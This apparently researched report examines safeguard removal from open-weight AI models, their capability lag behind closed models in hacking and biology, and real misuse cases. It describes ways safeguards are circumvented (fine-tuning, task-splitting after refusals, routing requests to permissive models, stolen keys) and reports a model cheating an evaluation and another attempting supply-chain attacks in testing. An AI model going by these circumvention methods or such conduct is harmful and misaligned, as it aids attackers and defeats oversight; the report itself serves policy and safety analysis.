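The most encouraging recent result comes from combining filtering with active suppression. Casper and colleagues had suggested that tamper-resistance methods might work better during pretraining than after it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried something similar in *DETER*, with medicine standing in for a dangerous subject. They filtered medical text out of the ordinary training data, but after every 50 ordinary steps they used some of it for one step that made the model worse at predicting such text. In a model with one billion parameters, an attacker then needed 20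 times as much medical text to undo the protection as with filtering alone. In a model about a ninth of that size, the attacker needed only three times as much.

Even after a twentyfold increase, the attacker needed only about two million tokens, roughly 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. The trend with model size is more interesting than the amount. If suppression also multiplied the $5,500 estimate by 20, restoring the knowledge to a model the size of GLM-5.3 would cost about $110,000. That would stop many individuals, but not a state. Nobody has tried this on a model anywhere near that large.

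Such methods are also limited because, as Tamirisa and colleagues note, an attacker who can afford a large share of the original training cost could instead train a model without safeguards.

### Giving the model the missing documents

An attacker may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of restoring it to the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well with the passages, though they had done badly without them.

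Adding another safeguard, called circuit breaking, to the filtered models protected them against this attack. Circuit breaking scrambles a model's internal activity when the model processes hazardous text, so the model struggles to use a passage even when it contains the answer. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the passages.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker lacks. O'Brien and colleagues observe that someone who can find the right document could also read it without a model. Their test was also the easiest case, since the researchers had already chosen the relevant passage. A person planning an attack would have to know what to look for, recognise a good source and notice when two sources conflicted. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than novices at finding technical answers online,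 and that models with more knowledge of a subject may likewise be better at this than models with less. To their knowledge, nobody had directly tested whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject but can consult documents about it can match a model that has that knowledge on long, realistic tasks. If it can't, filtering would hinder novices most, because they are least able to supply what the model lacks.

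This weakness can be useful in a closed model. The developer could leave hazardous biology out of the model and connect it to a database of the missing material only for vetted customers.

### Why hacking is harder to leave out than biology

Much of the knowledge needed for biological weapons is specialised, so a model can be good at law, programming and school biology without having read about how particular pathogens spread. The separation isn't perfect, and in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment the models also got somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine, but the damage to general knowledge was small.

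The skills needed for a cyberattack are mostly ordinary programming skills. Someone looking for a flaw in a program has to understand the code, work out what could go wrong and test the idea, whether they plan to repair the flaw or exploit it. A developer could remove tutorials on writing malware from the training data, but a model with these programming skills may not need them, and removing the skills too would ruin it as a programming assistant. Casper and colleagues list how to separate offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question.

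TAR's low scores on cybersecurity don't contradict this, because the test was multiple-choice and a model that can no longer name an attack may still be able to carry it out. The critics' claim that safeguards can be removed cheaply is therefore likely to hold for longer in cybersecurity than in biology.

Even in biology, filtering has to be thorough. Casper and colleagues report that filtering seems to work when developers remove most of a scientific field, and less well when they remove only a narrow topic. One attempt to apply filtering to OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective.

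Developers could also publish only part of a model. Casper and colleagues discuss keeping some layers on the developer's own server, so that nobody else can run the whole model. This would preserve some control, but attackers can easily reconstruct small missing parts of small models, and it is unclear how well large models would resist. Maiwald and colleagues describe training a model so that dangerous knowledge collects in a small part of its weights. The developer can delete that part before publishing the model and offer the complete version only to trusted users. This still works only if the dangerous ability can be separated from the model's other abilities, so it is more promising for biology than for hacking.

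### Partial protection and false confidence

A safeguard that a skilled person can remove for $50 may still stop someone who doesn't know how to fine-tune a model or where to find the data needed. It can also prevent accidents, since fine-tuning for a harmless purpose may weaken a model's refusals but is unlikely to teach it what it doesn't know about pathogens.

Better safeguards on open-weight models would also make jailbreak resistance in closed models more valuable. In the earlier invented example, the closed model's safeguards prevented 1.8 successful attacks when the stripped model had a 2% success rate. If filtering had lowered that rate to 1%, the closed model's safeguards would have prevented 2.4.

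This benefit could disappear if one skilled person restored the knowledge and uploaded the result. One upload would be enough, although people may be less willing to upload a model they have deliberately trained on weapons-related biology than one that merely lacks refusals, and websites might be quicker to remove it.

The argument against relying on partial protection is that people may overestimate it. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* warns that flawed tests can mislead policymakers and developers deciding whether to release a model. The risk is realistic because Tamirisa and colleagues hoped that tamper-resistant safeguards would give regulators a useful tool and help developers meet their legal duty to take reasonable care. A regulator who had accepted TAR's published averages would have approved a defence that failed when other researchers ran the same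 attacks a few more times.

More testing before release would help. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models included no tampering tests. As far as they knew, gpt-oss was the only one whose developer had reported trying to fine-tune it for harm before release.

A weak safeguard does little damage if the developer would have published the model anyway. It is much more dangerous if the developer publishes the model only because of it, since the developer can't take the weights back when someone breaks the safeguard.

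## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Removing a model's safeguards doesn't make it more capable, so the critics' argument also depends on how capable open-weight models are. Most estimates from 2026 put the best of them about four to seven months behind the best closed models. But closed models improved so much in those months that the difference in ability was often large. Nearly all the detailed evidence is about cyberattacks, and researchers know much less about the gap in biology.

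### Measuring the lag

Researchers estimate the capability lag by giving closed and open-weight models the same tests. They find the earliest closed model that scored as well as the best open-weight one, then count the months between the two releases.

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 when it came out on April 20, 2026. That was higher than the 150.0 that OpenAI's closed GPT-5 scored in August 2025, but lower than the 153.5 that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored in November, which put Kimi K2.6 about five months behind.

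These scores are uncertain, and Epoch AI resolves the uncertainty in favor of open-weight models. It recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and treats an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. By this rule, the lag averaged four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. Comparing the best estimate of each score would have given an average of six months.

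Closed models can pull further ahead in capability while the lag in months stays about the same. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI raised the record from 157.7 to 159.4 with GPT-5.5 Pro. Kimi K2.6 was still about five months behind, but the gap between it and the best closed model had grown from 6.1 points to 7.8. Over the whole period, the average gap was 8 points, roughly the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

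What a difference in ability means in practice depends on the task. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a method borrowed from exam scoring, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

On CAISI's charts, a 400-point increase in ability multiplies a model's odds of completing a task by ten. That would raise a 10% chance of success to 53%, and a 90% chance to 99%. A 400-point lead therefore matters much more for attacks the weaker model usually fails than for those it usually completes.

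### Estimates of the lag

In July 2026, UK AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyberattacks. It gave models 70 short tasks, some suitable for a data analyst with little security knowledge and some that would normally need an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model from June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

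The institute also tested whether models could carry out a long attack by themselves. It used The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours of work for a human expert. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, also found GLM-5.2 strongest on short, well-defined tasks.

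UK AISI's headline estimate is that the best open-weight model trails closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks, but on the simulated network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been among the best at hacking even when new. The institute is less confident in the network results because it has only a few such networks. It can't tell whether a model that got stuck lacked hacking skill or was just bad at long projects.

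Other groups have reached similar figures by different methods. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research put open models 5.7 months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch AI cybersecurity index and found a slightly longer lag for the newer GLM-5.3.

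| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4–7 months |
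| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Open models, cyber | 5.7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 months |

These estimates show no clear trend. UK AISI found that the lag had shortened, while Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose from three months to four. A 2024 Epoch AI report, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites, gave a range of 5 to 22 months depending on the task. It is also unclear whether open-weight models trail further in hacking than in general ability. CAISI found a shorter lag for hacking, and Epoch AI found a longer one.

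Estimates of the lag differ partly because they measure it up to different dates. UK AISI counts from the closed model's release to the open-weight model's release, so its figure is the lag on the day the open-weight model appears. The lag then grows until a better open-weight model comes out. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October result as matching closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Z.ai had launched GLM-5.3 two months earlier, so if they were counting back from October, the lag at launch was four or five months.

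These figures are mostly for models too large for a home computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cites an August 2025 analysis that found models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best AI within a year.

### Kimi K3 and the hardest steps

In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model, shortly before the company was due to publish its weights. They found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the best closed models.

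One test in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was ExploitBench, which contains 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model receives the flawed software and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. At best, the exploit lets an attacker run any program on the target's machine. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models achieved it for 20 on average.

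Kimi K3 did make progress on many of the flaws. It earned 32% of the available marks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, because ExploitBench gives credit for intermediate steps such as crashing the program. But an attacker who needs to take over a machine can't do much with a partial exploit.

Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best closed models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven of ten.

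These results give very different impressions of the lag. In April, Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model, became the first to complete The Last Ones, so Kimi K3 was only about three months behind if a single success counts. Kimi K3 hadn't yet produced a full exploit, so its lag on that measure couldn't be calculated.

How much reliability matters to an attacker depends on the consequences of failure. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. UK AISI estimated that a long run on its networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But repeating attempts doesn't help if a model always gets stuck at the same step, and on a real network each failure might alert the defenders. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders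 deliberately left a route through it. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone first gave it a way in.

### GLM-5.3 and the exploit gap

The finding that open-weight models couldn't build full exploits was soon out of date. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14, less than a month after the Kimi K3 assessment. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build full exploits on its own. Anthropic had first announced that ability in Mythos Preview that April.

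GLM-5.3 is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports results from Z.ai's own tests. On CyberGym, where a model must find a flaw in source code and confirm it by triggering an error, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (83.8%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%). On ExploitBench, it trailed both by more than 20 points.

| Model | Type | ExploitBench score | Tester |
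|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 24.4% | Z.ai |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 32.2% | Z.ai |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 76.5% | Z.ai |
| Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0% | Z.ai |

Testers run ExploitBench in slightly different ways (CAISI's own score for GLM-5.2 was 21.4%), so small differences in scores mean little. Still, GLM-5.3 seems to have roughly matched Mythos Preview about four months after Anthropic announced it. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models and is sceptical of the alarm over them, also thinks GLM-5.3 reached that level, but he disputes how much harm followed (Lambert 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*).

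Z.ai more than doubled its ExploitBench score in two months without training a new model from scratch. It trained GLM-5.2 further on a larger and more varied set of programming and security tasks, many of them built by AI agents. A low score for an open-weight model is therefore weak evidence of how the next version will perform, even if that version comes only a few weeks later.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on a more realistic problem. The makers of the Firefox browser publish the code for security fixes before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 used these fixes to identify the flaws and build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker could have used the exploits to access the files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious website.

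Starting from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, and the attacker still has to get people to visit the website. But Firefox has about 200 million users, so this is strong evidence that an open-weight model can be capable enough for a serious attack even when it is months behind the best closed models.

### The frontier moves again

By the time Epoch AI measured GLM-5.3's lag in October, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that its average success rate on tests of complete, multi-stage attacks was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the hard challenges in a set that uses real software and hardware, the rate rose from 17% to 39%, although neither model solved any challenge in the hardest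 group.

UK AISI had meanwhile spent five months designing and building a harder simulated network, called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no attack path deliberately built in. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 12 and typically needed 15.4 hours and $168.

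The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer couldn't have done the same without a jailbreak.

GLM-5.3 would probably have failed on Zero Energy, since GPT-5.6 Sol is better at building exploits and never succeeded. A stripped open-weight model may therefore be almost useless for attacking a network like Zero Energy, while a jailbroken GPT-6 Astra may be very dangerous. An open-weight model might be enough to attack something like The Last Ones.

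Closed models have improved quickly outside cybersecurity too. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's general index in November. An open-weight model that had just matched April's best closed model would be seven months behind and about 15 points short, nearly twice the average difference from earlier in the year. These figures don't measure whether attackers can do much harm in those months or whether defenders can use the time.

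### Willingness before stripping

The nonprofit SaferAI, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind on cyber and biology tasks, also recorded refusals. According to The Next Web, the unmodified model refused none of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the cyber tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish testing it.

CAISI's results were more mixed, apparently because it phrased its requests in different ways. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 obviously malicious requests, even with a well-known jailbreak, but it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that stated no malicious purpose.

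Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argues that the most capable model isn't necessarily the riskiest. A closed model six months ahead of open-weight ones is of no use to an attacker if it refuses every request, but someone who jailbreaks it may gain that extra capability.

### The thin evidence on biology

There seems to be no biology study comparable to UK AISI's work on hacking, and the institute warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. The most direct evidence on biology is SaferAI's test, which covers only one open-weight model. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American models on sensitive biology questions, but it measured only how willing the models were to answer and how detailed their answers were, not whether the answers were correct.

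Ordinary science tests also leave the size of the gap unclear. CAISI gave several models GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, close to the closed models Opus 4.8 (90.9%), Mythos Preview (92.9%) and GPT-5.5 (95.5%), with a standard error of about two points each. Because all four models answered nearly every question correctly, the test can't show how they would differ on harder problems. On FrontierScience, a set of harder science problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and the three closed models scored between 79% and 83%.

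Broad factual knowledge may be a weakness of open-weight models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 answered only 34% of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test, well below other leading models. It scored 42.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, behind some older closed models. Z.ai had focused on programming and agent tasks, where software can check whether an attempt worked. Laboratory protocols are much harder to check automatically, so the lag in hacking could shrink while the lag in biology stays the same.

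Open-weight models are plausibly only a few months behind closed ones in biology, but the evidence is much weaker than it is for cyberattacks.

### Learning from closed models' answers

Open-weight developers may be catching up partly through distillation, which here means training their models on the outputs of closed models that are usually stronger. This can be much cheaper than working out independently how to produce equally good answers. Distillation shortens the lag but can't easily eliminate it, because developers can't collect a model's answers until that model is available.

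Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to the outlet's request for comment. Distillation is possible but far from established. GPT-5.5 had been out for less than eight weeks when Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which would have left little time to collect its answers and train on them. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* offers a simpler explanation, that Z.ai is very good at building models and has worked on this series for longer than almost anyone else in the industry, though this doesn't rule out distillation.

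Safeguards on a closed model may not prevent distillation from narrowing the gap. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, a 2026 study, found that open-weight models became better at hazardous chemistry after training on answers from closed models whose safeguards were working. The training narrowed the gap in ability between the open-weight models and an unrestricted closed model by about 40%.

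In the invented example with 60 attackers, closing 40% of the gap between the two models would raise the stripped model's success rate from 2% to 3.2%. The closed model's safeguards would then prevent about 1.1 successful attacks instead of 1.8. A closed model can therefore make stripped models more dangerous without anyone jailbreaking it.

Better jailbreak resistance can stop people from collecting openly harmful answers, but not ordinary ones. To prevent that, a developer would have to notice that a customer was gathering answers on a large scale, or restrict who could use the model. Resellers make both harder because they hide who the real customers are.

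### Why the true lag may be longer or shorter

The published figures may understate how far open-weight models trail the frontier because, as Epoch AI points out, closed developers don't always release their best models. Anthropic, for instance, initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. This matters less for jailbreaks, since outsiders can't jailbreak a model they can't access. The gap that matters to an attacker is between a stripped open-weight model and the best closed model they could otherwise have used.

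Another bias comes from the tests themselves. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. CAISI's programming results fit this. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%. PortBench is also a different and harder kind of test, so it's unclear how much of the wider gap comes from its being private. Some high scores may not reflect ability at all. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model cheated in one of Irregular's evaluations.

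On the other hand, testers may not get the best performance out of open-weight models. UK AISI made no special effort to do so and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. Test settings can make a large difference. Lyptus Research estimated that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take a human 3.1 hours when it could process and produce two million tokens of text, and 10.5 hours when it could use ten million. Attackers with their own hardware can run a model for as long as they can afford and train it further for the kind of attack they have in mind.

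Longer runs also help closed models, so they narrow the gap only if open-weight models gain more from them. Further training more clearly favors attackers with open weights, because the developer of a closed model can refuse to offer it.

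## What people who misuse AI actually use

The critics' argument also assumes that people who can't jailbreak a closed model will switch to a stripped one. Developers' reports from 2026 show that some people who misuse AI do change models when a safeguard stops them. In the best-documented cases, they moved to another company's model or to a weaker model from the same company. The reports contain no clear example of someone switching to a stripped model, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because someone using a private copy would rarely appear in them.

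People who misuse AI have reasons to stay with a closed model. It may be better at the task, they don't need data-centre hardware to use it, and it comes with convenient tools they may already use for other work. Refusals, logs and bans are reasons to switch to an open-weight model. These reasons matter more to some people than to others. A state agency can afford the hardware but may want the best model available, while a lone extremist may be content with a weaker model and unable to run a large one.

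People can also switch models for only part of their work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly finding misusers who seemed to use several models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that one group asked ChatGPT for help with phishing software that the group wanted to run on DeepSeek.

### Biologists who wanted Claude

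The most detailed public record is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable cases, not typical ones. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, all involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models rather than the better-guarded Fable or Mythos. The newer safeguards may explain this, but Fable 5 was available for only about two months of the period.

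Five of the cases concern biology, and only one began with a blocked request. In that case, in May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute.

In another case, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates the models gave mostly clerical help.

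The classifiers did little in the other three cases. A reseller's customer used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The application was on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, but it proposed weakening a virus, so the classifiers let it through. Two other researchers used Claude to study or redesign venoms and toxins, mostly for what they said were medical purposes. Anthropic had designed its classifiers mainly to keep novices from making known weapons, but these cases involved new research by specialists.

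Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. Research on how bird flu adapts to mammals could help someone spot a dangerous strain early or create one. The scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. One of the toxin researchers told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague, which is suspicious but could also be ordinary secrecy. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

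These cases are therefore weak evidence about people who want to build a biological weapon, but better evidence of how much trained biologists want to use a leading closed model. Anthropic doesn't offer its service where these biologists work, so they or their resellers disguised where their requests came from. They could have downloaded an open-weight model instead, so they presumably thought Claude was better or easier to use.

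### Hackers who steal access

Some criminals steal access to closed models. They search public code, mobile apps and the systems they break into for API keys, the codes that let a company's software use a paid model. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media outlets and related organisations entirely on stolen keys. The activist went after 42 targets and got into at least 14. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

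A stolen API key makes logging and bans weaker deterrents, because the logs identify the key's owner and a ban first affects the owner's account. The owner also pays for the computing, whereas an attacker who runs a model stripped of its safeguards has to pay for hardware.

Demand for the best models is strong enough to support a black market. The February issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes Xanthorox, a service that criminals advertise as an independent model but that runs on jailbroken commercial ones. Anthropic found a group that advertised cheap access to Claude, gave customers a different model, and stole their real Claude logins. Another group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released.

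Many attackers had little reason to switch to open-weight models because Claude was already helping them. A Russian espionage group used it to run much of a campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Whenever a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. A Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, had Claude search for flaws in network equipment around the clock, and one of its automated searches found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Anthropic eventually banned these accounts, but its safeguards had not stopped Claude from doing the work.

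Others kept using Claude after it refused their requests. It refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian hacker, who then had more success by splitting the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. Claude also blocked many requests from members of a group in Yemen that was developing guided rockets, but they kept using it. Within hours of a test launch that apparently failed, they asked Claude what had gone wrong.

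### What people did after a refusal

Anthropic found the clearest example of switching when it investigated the chikungunya application. It found that the request would normally have gone through an online platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists. The platform's developer regarded Claude's refusals as a problem for customers, and built a system that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator regained access within days. The developer then extended the system to send biology questions to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if a forbidden question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code after being told that the aim was to reduce excessive refusals.

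So one developer had made switching models effortless for dozens of scientists, who didn't need to know which model would answer them. Anthropic does not name the other models or say whether their weights are public. It is also unclear how good those models' answers were.

Z.ai responded to safeguards similarly. Anthropic says that before GLM-5.3 was released, Z.ai's staff tried to collect answers about hacking from Fable, but gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. It says they then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, specifically because they thought these had weaker safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its account makes the earlier suspicion that Z.ai learned from closed models' answers much more plausible. Anthropic attributes over 3.4 million exchanges in 17 days to Z.ai.

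OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a campaign that went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. About two weeks after ChatGPT refused, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The planners may have used another model or written the plan themselves. The campaign achieved little, and most of the posts OpenAI found had almost no readers.

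Privately run models appear in these reports, usually alongside closed ones. The same user described a much larger Chinese operation that ran the open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen on its own machines. Anthropic found that a Chinese military researcher had used Claude to write software for suppressing air defences and connected that software to a privately run model. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for the country's intelligence service, but the finished system runs on local models, so banning the consultant didn't shut it down.

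Neither company reports that these users had stripped the local models of their safeguards, or that they had moved to private hardware because of refusals. The users may have wanted secrecy or lower costs. Chinese operators also do not always choose Chinese models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more groups, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write propaganda about American technology. OpenAI could not determine why they had chosen an American model.

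The effect of a refusal depends on which model the person uses next. The bird flu researcher ended up with a much weaker model, so the safeguards reduced the help available even though the research continued. In the earlier invented example, all 60 people stopped by better safeguards switched to the best stripped model. The safeguards prevent more harm than that example suggests if some of these people instead settle for an old closed model because it is familiar, and less if they find a strong competing model with weak safeguards, as Z.ai's staff apparently did.

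### Terrorists may not need to switch

Most terrorists lack the resources of state scientists and professional hackers, but they may be able to get help from an ordinary model without jailbreaking it or stripping its safeguards. In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism published a pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, based on nearly 2,500 graded responses from 27 models. Four were closed and 23 were open-weight, including two that other people had already stripped of their safeguards. The testers wrote three versions of each request: one with a harmful purpose, one with no particular purpose, and one presented as coming from a researcher. They submitted each version once, without a jailbreak or a follow-up.

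The models complied with 17% of requests when the stated purpose was harmful and 42% when it was research, although the technical content was the same. Changing the stated purpose is much easier than finding the hardware to run another model. The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests, so someone who switched to one would still be refused far less often.

About a third of the responses from the 27 models tested gave real help with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack, beyond what an ordinary search would find. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of requests about topics such as planning and avoiding detection. Fifteen models gave at least one answer that went beyond what the testers could find in public sources about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

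Tech Against Terrorism concludes that whether a model is open or closed is not the main dividing line. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, did best, with China's MiniMax close behind. The comparison includes only four closed models, which is too few to show how closed models behave in general. The conclusion also applies only to unmodified models, since anyone with the skill can strip Falcon3's safeguards but no one outside Anthropic can strip Claude's. But it does mean that a person refused by one model may find another unmodified model that complies.

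The organisation also tracks real cases. By July it had recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which someone used AI for practical help. These cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The totals can't show how many of those deaths would have happened without AI, or how many attackers switched tools after a refusal. The range of tools does suggest that terrorists have not all settled on the same model.

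### Why private use leaves so few traces

Developers have no logs of what people do with private copies of a model, so public records will contain far more misuse of closed models, even if misuse of private copies is more common.

Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that 1,000 people misuse AI. Closed developers catch 10% of those who use their services. Of those who run a private copy of an open-weight model, police or security researchers identify 0.5% and work out which model they used.

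| | Most misusers use closed models | Most misusers use private copies |
|---|---|---|
| People using closed models | 800 | 200 |
| People using private copies | 200 | 800 |
| Closed-model users caught | 80 | 20 |
| Private users identified | 1 | 4 |
| Closed models' share of known cases | 99% | 83% |

After three quarters of the closed-model users have left, closed models still account for 83% of known cases. Developers catch 20 people instead of 80. Most of the people who left have only moved to where developers can't see them, but developers might conclude from the drop that their safeguards deterred people.

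Records of real misuse have the same limits. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running programs with Claude, which suggests that convenient tools attract attackers too. But the study included only accounts that Anthropic had caught and knew enough about to classify, so it can't show what share of all hackers use Claude or whether that share is growing.

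AI developers also tend to learn that a user has switched to another model only if the user keeps using theirs or returns to it. Anthropic found out about the virology platform's other models because the platform's developer was still using Claude to write code. OpenAI learned that the campaign against Takaichi had gone ahead because the user came back to ChatGPT. If either user had left for good after the first refusal, the logs would have ended there. Logs of closed models can also have gaps, as when the virology platform's customers reached Claude through services that didn't keep the content of their requests.

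Investigators may not be able to tell from an attack which AI model the attacker used. The May 2026 issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a criminal group's program for exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google is confident that the criminals used AI, partly because the program had unusually neat explanatory notes and an invented severity score. It does not believe they used Gemini, and it names no other model. They might have used a closed model, an ordinary open-weight model or one stripped of its safeguards.

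Some malware reveals more about which model was used because it queries the model while running, so its code must include the model's address. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that PROMPTSPY, a program that takes control of Android phones, sends a description of the screen to Gemini and follows the instructions it receives. But if the attacker ran a model on a private server, the code might reveal only the server's address.

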